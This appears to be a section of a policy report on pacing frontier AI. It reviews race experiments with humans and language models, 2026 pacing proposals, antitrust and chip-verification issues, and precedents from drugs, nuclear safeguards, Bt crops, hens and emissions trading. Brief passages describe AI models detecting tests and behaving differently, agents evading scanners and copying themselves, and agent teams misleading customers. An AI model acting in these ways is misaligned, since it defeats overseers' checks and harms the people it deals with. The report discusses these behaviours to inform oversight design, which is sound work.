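*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choices. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5. Safe earned 1 point against Safe and 0.6 against Unsafe, while Unsafe earned 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe.

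The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, averaging nine rounds. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or half that for a tie. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

Under these rules, a little haste carries little risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even in the 90% group, and the player's expected total rises to about 99.

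Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

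The researchers added the 10% group after the first results differed from their model. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and for the way partners influence each other. The groups were also recruited months apart and differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

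The remaining findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after seeing the data, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest is that players responded to their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%. However, the effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance in an analysis that allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

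The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if players' first choices are excluded. In a simpler analysis that pools all situations, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

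Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would take fewer risks without one. Players also knew for certain what their opponent had done in the last move, and laboratories do not have that certainty about their rivals. If people do copy each other's haste, reliable information about a rival's restraint should help an agreement last, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test an agreement.

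### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) described the same race with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average.

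People varied much more than any single model did. A computer sorted most of the races into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two of them. If many companies relied on the same model to decide how fast to release products, they might all race the same way. Depending on the model, that could make an agreement easier to keep or a race harder to stop.

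However, the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues' main test of comprehension used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Their comparisons are also exploratory, and a model's choices in a short game are weak evidence of how it would advise a real laboratory.

Pham and colleagues also reconstructed the evolutionary model that accompanied the human experiment. In its main setting, with strong selection, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time for the three levels of risk. The human players' choices were far from these predictions. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by making selection very weak and adding much random behaviour, so the match is little evidence of how selection would work among real developers.

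### The pacing proposals of 2026

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. The letter later had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It states that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that the world has the option of buying time, but it does not commit its signatories to slow down.

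Amodei went further in September with Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies;
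- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

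The wait would slow development most when AI is speeding it up most. If a new generation takes nine months to build, a 90-day wait extends the cycle to a year. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. But developers could do other research during the wait, so the actual delay would probably be smaller.

Amodei also believes that one careful company can lead others to be more careful. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives careful companies an advantage in hiring. It presumably works best for practices that are a small burden compared with losing a good researcher, and less well for giving up months of a lead.

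The plan drew support and suspicion. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind calling for strict limits on the same day, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a cool reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy by major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

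*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked why the laboratories needed the government's permission to slow down. The payoff table gives a partial answer, since a developer that slows down alone earns almost nothing. But a company can adopt evaluators and published risk assessments by itself, and these hurt it much less than losing the race.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower race could protect its lead. He agrees that competition between unrestrained companies is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check the rule's details, but it does not make the rule wrong. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable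 models and letting an independent agency set the waiting period.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would help detect breaches, a capacity the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. To change the payoffs for a state that wants to race, the compact would also need to impose heavy penalties for breaches.

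### When cooperation is illegal

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on a slowdown by themselves. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions may not protect the developers. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

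European law leaves more room for such arguments. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would benefit from lower bills. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to meet a common safety standard is therefore more likely to be allowed than an agreement on release dates, and an agreement to do less testing has no chance of being allowed.

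Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Congress could exempt specific safety agreements, or it could impose the same wait on everyone by law. The second option would not require the companies to agree, and it would cover a developer that refused to sign an agreement.

### What happened to earlier promises

In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect model weights, among other things. More companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting weights was only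 17%. Companies may take more precautions than they disclose, especially on security, but undisclosed precautions cannot give rivals a reason to trust them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. Most published a framework, but each company chose its own limits and could change them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This policy resembles the strategy of the players who chose Safe until their opponent chose Unsafe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued.

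These promises had no agreed penalty and little outside checking, so their record does not show that enforceable pledges would fail. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission may have grounds to act against it for deceiving customers, but the company can avoid this by changing the promise first.

The US government now also has a voluntary scheme that can give it access to new models up to 30 days early. Scribner reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and that Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. A government that can force models offline can also enforce a promise made by companies under its control, but not one made by their foreign rivals.

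### Checking chips and data centres

States that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to catch each other cheating, and large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose an agreement limits each run to 10²⁶ calculations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A secret cluster of 10,000 such chips would use about 15 megawatts and take more than nine months to reach the limit.

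Inspectors could use those months to find the cluster. Suppose it is in one of 50 declared data centres, and inspectors visit five at random each month. If they would recognise the run on sight, they have a 61% chance of finding it within nine months. With ten visits a month, the chance rises to 87%, and the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of $10 million a month falls from about $16 million to $12 million.

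Recognising a training run is a separate problem, because a room of chips looks the same whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. A developer would hand over its training history, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the history matched the records.

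Inspections of declared sites do not show whether undeclared ones exist. To rule those out, inspectors need to know how many chips exist and who has them, so the agreement depends on the same sales records and location checks as export controls. If China has received roughly a million restricted chips, as Nanos and colleagues' estimate implies, it would have enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Inspectors could not certify that China was keeping to a limit without locating those chips.

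Export controls reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to track, but they also give anyone who has bought smuggled chips a reason to hide them. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. For this to work, the two governments might need an amnesty that lets owners declare smuggled chips without losing them.

Counting chips cannot verify some commitments, such as the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which depends on which model a developer uses for its own research. The same chips could be running the old model or the new one. An evaluator inside the company could find out, but China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their laboratories. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify between states, although it would have to fall over time. If algorithms keep halving the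 computing power needed every eight months, a run one-eighth the size would produce an equally capable model after two years.

Chip suppliers can also penalise a developer that breaks the agreement by refusing to sell to it. The agreement then passes the fixed-behaviour test, but only while the suppliers are in countries that support it. China is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American controls, so the threat of cutting off its supply will probably be weaker in ten years than it is now.

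## Precedents for controlling what spreads

Four earlier attempts to control what spreads bear on AI policy: nuclear inspections, the approval of new drugs, the management of insects that feed on genetically modified crops, and a breeding experiment with hens. Nuclear inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium for more than half a century to check that states keep a promise not to build nuclear weapons. For each case, it matters whether the harm fell, how good the evidence is that the policy caused the fall, what the policy cost, how people or animals got around it, and how closely it resembles AI policy.

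Drug regulators and nuclear inspectors restrict access to things that don't reproduce or adapt to controls. Insects and hens do reproduce, and the people managing them deliberately tried to influence which variants left descendants. Of these four cases, only the insects and hens are therefore strict precedents for the selection framing. Drug approval and nuclear safeguards are closer to the deployment filters and chip controls that governments use or propose for AI.

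### Drug approval after 1962

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962, Congress also required companies to prove in controlled trials that the drug worked, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it. Today a drug typically goes through a small trial for safety, a larger one to find the right dose, and then trials with hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

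Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, notes that the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm became known. It cites two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out either, because animal test results depended on the strain of rodent. If they are right, delay protected Americans more than the accuracy of any test did.

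In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the harm done by the delay. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute credits him with pioneering cost-benefit analysis of the new rule. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a model of the market before 1962 to predict what would have happened without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page critical of the agency, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, or about 200 more over eight years than companies actually introduced.

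Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, lists his other results. He found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and raised consumers' bills by $50 million a year, while the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen. He put the law's net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

That last finding is the weakest. Peltzman reasoned that if many drugs had been useless before 1962, doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them, and he saw little sign of this in the sales figures. But doctors often cannot tell whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway, which is why controlled trials are needed. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of them (31%) ineffective. This suggests that the earlier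 approval process had let through many useless drugs, though it does not show how much patients had wasted on them, because it counts products rather than sales.

The FDA's defenders argued that the number of new drugs fell because researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. Critics replied that the fall was much steeper in the United States than elsewhere. In 1978, the economist Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore probably caused part of the American decline, and something common to both countries caused the rest. According to an older Cato Institute article, developing a drug in 1976 cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Peltzman attributed only a doubling of the cost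 to the law, and inflation explains some of the difference.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) adds a harm that Peltzman left out: while patients wait for a drug, some use treatments outside the FDA's control that may be unsafe or useless. Mulligan argues that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the wider economy recover. He also finds that easier entry for generic drugs lowered prices by more than enough to make up for the innovation it discouraged. Neither result shows that the agency should stop requiring trials, since the vaccines went through large ones.

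People also get around the filter after approval. American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and about a fifth of prescriptions are for such uses. An AI licence would have the same weakness if a company got a model approved as a writing assistant and customers then used it to give medical advice. Strict licensing could also push people towards downloaded models that no one has tested, much as patients turned to unapproved treatments.

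AI resembles drugs less closely in testing. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developer may update it every few weeks, whereas a pill works the same way inside and outside a trial and keeps the same formula for years. But regulators of both have a similar reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product and seldom notices when they delay a good one. Lo and Zhao's model implies that this bias towards caution would do harm in the case of AI, since penalising good systems removes the incentive to comply.

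### Counting uranium and plutonium

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty therefore belongs to the incentive framing, although the inspections also help control materials.

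The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. It counts fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, which is roughly enough for a first bomb. For each site, inspectors calculate

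missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. Then 40 kg is missing, enough for five bombs. But if the plant can measure its throughput only to within 1%, its figures could be off by 80 kg, which may explain the whole gap. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and dust samples, and they aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of unused plutonium within a month.

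In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which tested a device in 1974, there were seven in 1975, and there are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

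Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared, but this is weak evidence that inspections slowed them. Forecasters in the 1960s mostly counted countries that would be able to build a bomb, and many of those had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Inspections may have helped by assuring each country that its neighbours were not building a bomb either, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

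The failures show more clearly what inspections can do. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq had signed the treaty but ran a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War because they had been checking only the material Iraq declared. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, and most states have since accepted it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the plutonium figures in 1992, but enforcement failed, and the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

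Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them to enrich uranium in Pakistan, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls on nuclear material could not recover the designs, just as controls on chips cannot recover published model weights.

Nuclear inspections are cheap for what they might prevent. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on inspections covering more than 1,300 sites. But inspections depend on continued access. Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. In the months after the attacks, the agency could no longer verify where that uranium was.

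AI chips resemble fissile material in being physical, hard to make and possible to count. They are easier to control in one respect, because a secret training run needs thousands of chips, while a person could carry enough plutonium for a bomb. In other respects they are harder to control. Millions of chips serve ordinary customers, whereas very few civilian users need highly enriched uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved every eight months. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, the threshold of 25 kg would drop to about 3 kg in two years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller losses.

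### Slowing resistance in insects

Bt crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain caterpillars and beetles. Insects that survive the poison can pass their resistance to their offspring. To slow the spread of resistance, regulators in several countries tell farmers to plant a *refuge*, an area of ordinary plants where insects survive whether or not they are resistant.

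Refuges work best when an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on the crop. Suppose the gene makes up 0.1% of all copies, so that one insect in a million has two. If every plant is a Bt plant, only those insects survive, and all their offspring are resistant. If a fifth of the plants are ordinary, the few resistant survivors nearly all mate with insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one copy and die on the Bt crop. When insects lay their eggs evenly and mate at random, the gene's frequency p changes in each generation to

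p′ = p × (f + (1 − f) × p) / (f + (1 − f) × p²)

where f is the share of ordinary plants. With a 20% refuge, the gene takes roughly 260 generations to rise from 0.1% to half. With a 5% refuge, it takes about 60. The strategy is much weaker if one copy gives some protection. If a tenth of the insects with a single copy survive on the crop, the 20% refuge delays resistance by only 17 generations, or about four years for a pest that breeds four times a year.

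Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, compared how four countries managed resistance. Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, followed a single cotton pest in the United States, China and India. Their findings, with those of Knight, Head and Rogers (2021), in *Successful development and implementation of a practical proactive resistance management plan*, show how much the outcomes differed:

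| Place and pest | Refuges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, pink bollworm, 1996–2005 | Compulsory; most growers complied | The crop kept working, and a later programme eradicated the pest |
| Australia, two bollworm species | Compulsory under growers' contracts, with audits | No detectable rise in resistance genes in more than 20 years |
| India, pink bollworm | Compulsory, but most growers planted none | Resistance to the first Bt cotton by 2008, and widespread resistance to its successor by 2015 |
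| Brazil, fall armyworm | Voluntary; perhaps a fifth of growers took part | Resistance and severe losses |
| China's Yangtze valley, pink bollworm | No requirement, but farmers' seed came to include about 25% ordinary plants | A small rise in resistance reversed between 2011 and 2015 |

Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance in the pink bollworm involves the same genes in all three countries, so they attribute the different outcomes to management. Other differences could still matter. Arizona, for example, has far fewer cotton growers than India, and it eradicated the pest partly by releasing sterile moths. The best evidence comes from China, because farmers there were not trying to manage resistance when they switched to second-generation hybrid seed. The seed was cheaper, and a quarter of the plants it produced happened to be ordinary cotton. Resistance then fell, as a model of the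 change predicted.

Worldwide, refuges have delayed resistance more than they have prevented it. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 combinations of a pest, a country and a Bt protein. Resistance had made the crop less effective in 3 of them by 2005 and in 26 by 2020, while in 30 others the pests were still as vulnerable as before. The number of cases in which resistance has reduced effectiveness has since reached at least 35, according to *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (2026). Even Australia has some insects that resist the newest protein, according to ISAAA's *CSIRO Scientists Identify Gene Behind Bt Cotton Resistance Against Bollworms* (2025).

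Farmers who plant a refuge bear its cost immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others. In the southern United States, maize growers must plant at least 20% ordinary maize, but Alsdorf (2025), in *Bt Corn and Refuge*, reports that many don't because they expect a smaller harvest. They may also be misjudging their own interests. A 2025 study, summarised by Beckwith in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, estimated that planting too much of one kind of Bt maize would cost growers $1.6 billion over time, mainly in eastern states with few rootworms. *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (Purdue University, 2025) reports one of the researchers as saying that many farmers plant more of this seed than is profitable for them. Better information might therefore achieve part of what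 a penalty would.

In the United States, the government requires seed companies to check on growers, and a company must stop selling the seed to anyone it catches breaking the rules twice in five years, but the grower can then buy from a competitor. Australian growers had no alternative because a single company supplied the technology. Carrière and colleagues warn against giving the monopoly too much credit, because South Africa also began with one supplier, and pests there still became resistant quickly after few farmers planted refuges. Australian cotton growers had already been through a crisis when pests became resistant to their sprays, and their own association helped write and enforce the rules.

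In India, approved seed companies supplied refuge seed in a separate bag, and nobody checked whether the more than seven million growers planted it. Illegal Bt seed came without refuge seed. Since 2018, India has promoted bags with Bt and refuge seed already mixed. Nobody has to check the fields when the seed is mixed, but mixing works badly when pest larvae crawl from one plant to the next. Similarly, an AI safeguard that cloud companies apply to every customer by default would be harder to skip than one that each customer has to set up.

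The refuge has no direct equivalent in AI. It works because resistant insects mate with susceptible ones, while an AI agent that evades detection can copy itself exactly. Leaving some detectable agents alone would not make the copies of evasive ones easier to detect.

Another tactic, putting two different poisons in the same plant, carries over better. Suppose ten in a million unauthorised agents can evade one scanner, and ten in a million can evade another that works in an unrelated way. Only one in ten billion can evade both, so a population of a million has about a 0.01% chance of containing one. If investigators use the first scanner alone until the agents that evade it have multiplied, only the second can still catch those agents. Carrière and colleagues report the same problem in crops, where adding a second poison helps less once pests resist the first.

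Bt refuges are a precedent for managing selection, in this case among insects, but the rules had to be enforced on farmers. They worked where growers expected to lose their seed supply for breaking them or cared about keeping the crop effective, and failed where growers had neither reason to comply. A government trying to control which AI systems spread would likewise have to influence the people who run them.

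### Choosing whole cages of hens

The biologist William Muir didn't need anyone's cooperation to control which of his hens bred. His problem was choosing the right measure. Egg producers used to keep hens in crowded cages, where some pecked others to death, and breeding from the best individual layers can make this worse. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain the reason with a formula for a hen's value as a parent:

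total value = effect on her own output + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

where n is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose a hen in a cage of nine inherits a tendency to lay 20 more eggs a year than average, but her aggression costs each of the other eight hens 5 eggs. Her total value is 20 − 40 = −20. A breeder who ranks hens individually would keep her, and a breeder who ranks cages would probably not.

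Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a line of White Leghorns that he started in 1982. He housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Between the second and sixth generations, the line changed as follows:

| Measure | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
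| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Longer survival accounts for roughly three-fifths of the extra eggs, since 348 days at the old laying rate would have produced about 181 eggs. By the sixth generation, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did in individual cages (9.1%). This suggests breeding had removed most of the danger from cage-mates, and Muir thought it might make beak trimming unnecessary.

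Selection over generations is a convincing explanation for so large a change, but Muir did not keep a comparison line in identical cages, selected by individual performance. A bad year may also have caused some of the early deaths. Commercial hens give an idea of what individual selection can do. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* cites a strain that laid significantly more eggs after more than 20 years of selection for output, while deaths from aggression and related behaviour rose about tenfold among birds with untrimmed beaks.

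Muir later made the missing comparison, using Japanese quail kept in groups of 16. According to Ellen and colleagues, he selected one line for the birds' effects on both their own weight and their groupmates', and another only for their effects on their own weight. After six generations, the first line was significantly heavier and its death rate had fallen slightly, while the second was no heavier and had a higher death rate. Muir bred both lines for body weight, so the different results are good evidence that the level of selection matters.

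The gains have been smaller in commercial breeding. Ellen and colleagues selected hens at a breeding company by how long their relatives survived in family cages. They compared three generations of selected hens with a control group. The selected hens lived 13 days longer in one generation, 12 days less in another, and 19 days longer in the third. Survival also differed by 20% between birds of the same generation kept at two locations. The company had to choose parents before most of the survival data were in, which weakened selection. Choosing whole families also increases inbreeding.

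Muir's success is little evidence about evasion, because hens cannot study the test or perform differently for it. But it does apply to a company that keeps its best AI agents and deletes the rest. The company could test each agent in a team of its own copies, where obstructing teammates would hurt those copies. If it instead scored agents individually in mixed teams, an agent could gain by taking credit for others' work. Copies are more closely related than any of Muir's hens, and Ellen and colleagues' equations show that when all members of a group are genetically identical, even selection on individual scores favours those that make the group do better.

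This works only for harm inside the team. In Muir's cages, the victims were also layers, so every death reduced the score. A team of sales agents that cooperates perfectly to mislead customers would score well, because the score doesn't count harm to customers. The company would have to include that harm, for example by subtracting refunds and complaints over the following year from each team's sales.

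## Precedents for changing what decision-makers gain or lose

Indian cotton growers who planted no refuge usually lost nothing at the time. Incentive policies try to penalize such choices or reward better ones. Five of these policies have long enough records to judge: the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a 1994 law that limited lawsuits against aircraft makers, the ceiling on American nuclear liability, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the ban on biological weapons. The aircraft law and the nuclear ceiling reduced what companies could lose, so they test the effects of liability by limiting it.

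### Permits to emit sulphur dioxide

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990, Congress set out to cut American emissions by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, describe the method. Each power station needed a permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted. The rule covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, when the government limited their total emissions to 8.95 million tons a year. Companies received allowances free and could use, sell or save them.

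Suppose two power stations each emit 10,000 tons and receive 8,000 allowances. One can cut its emissions for $100 a ton and the other for $600. If each cuts 2,000 tons, the total cost is $1.4 million. With trading, the first can cut 4,000 tons for $400,000 and sell its 2,000 spare allowances to the second for $300 each. Emissions fall by the same amount, the total cost drops by $1 million, and both companies are better off.

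Power stations cut their emissions by 36% between 1990 and 2004 while generating 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010, emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons. The programme cost $0.5–2 billion a year, at least 15% and perhaps 90% less than rules dictating the method would have cost. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that it brought benefits of $59–116 billion a year. More than 95% of these benefits came from people breathing cleaner air, although Congress had mainly wanted to protect lakes and forests, which recovered slowly.

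The allowance programme accounts for about two-thirds of the emissions reductions in the early years, and cheaper rail freight for the other third. Congress had deregulated the railways by 1980, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half, so emissions were already falling before trading began.

Nearly all of the first-phase reductions came from power stations that changed what they did, mostly by burning different coal or fitting equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke. Only 3% of the units closed, and they accounted for 2% of the reductions. In terms of Price's equation, the programme worked almost entirely through changes in behaviour rather than selection among power stations.

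Companies had little reason to cheat, and compliance was nearly 100%. Meters measured emissions continuously, and companies paid a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without an allowance. An allowance cost $273 at the government's 2004 auction, so a company would have gained by cheating only if its chance of being caught was below about one in seven.

Rules from the 1970s limited sulphur dioxide in the air near each power station. Power companies got around them by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas away to fall as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind. The 1990 law counted tons emitted at the source, so taller chimneys no longer helped companies comply.

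The market eventually collapsed because the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency tighten the limit after researchers discovered how much the pollution harmed health. The agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule, and the price of an allowance passed $1,200 in 2005. A court struck the rule down in July 2008, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules restricted trading between states so much that allowances sold for $0.56 in 2012.

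A government could issue tradable allowances for the computing power that developers use in training, but they would probably work less well than allowances for sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide does harm as it accumulates, so cutting total emissions reduces the harm no matter who emits. An AI catastrophe, however, might come from a single system, and a careful developer could sell its allowances to a hasty one that builds such a system. The government would also have to lower the limit on total computing power every year to keep up with better algorithms.

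### Lawsuits over old aircraft

American makers of small aircraft faced a wave of lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Manufacturers could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and some had been in business since the 1920s. In 1994, Congress ended their liability for aircraft that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats.

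Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to measure how liability affects the people who use a product. This is usually difficult, because a change in liability also leads manufacturers to change the product. But a manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago. If accidents become less common after the manufacturer's liability for an aircraft ends, the reason must be a change in the behavior of its pilots and owners, who can no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

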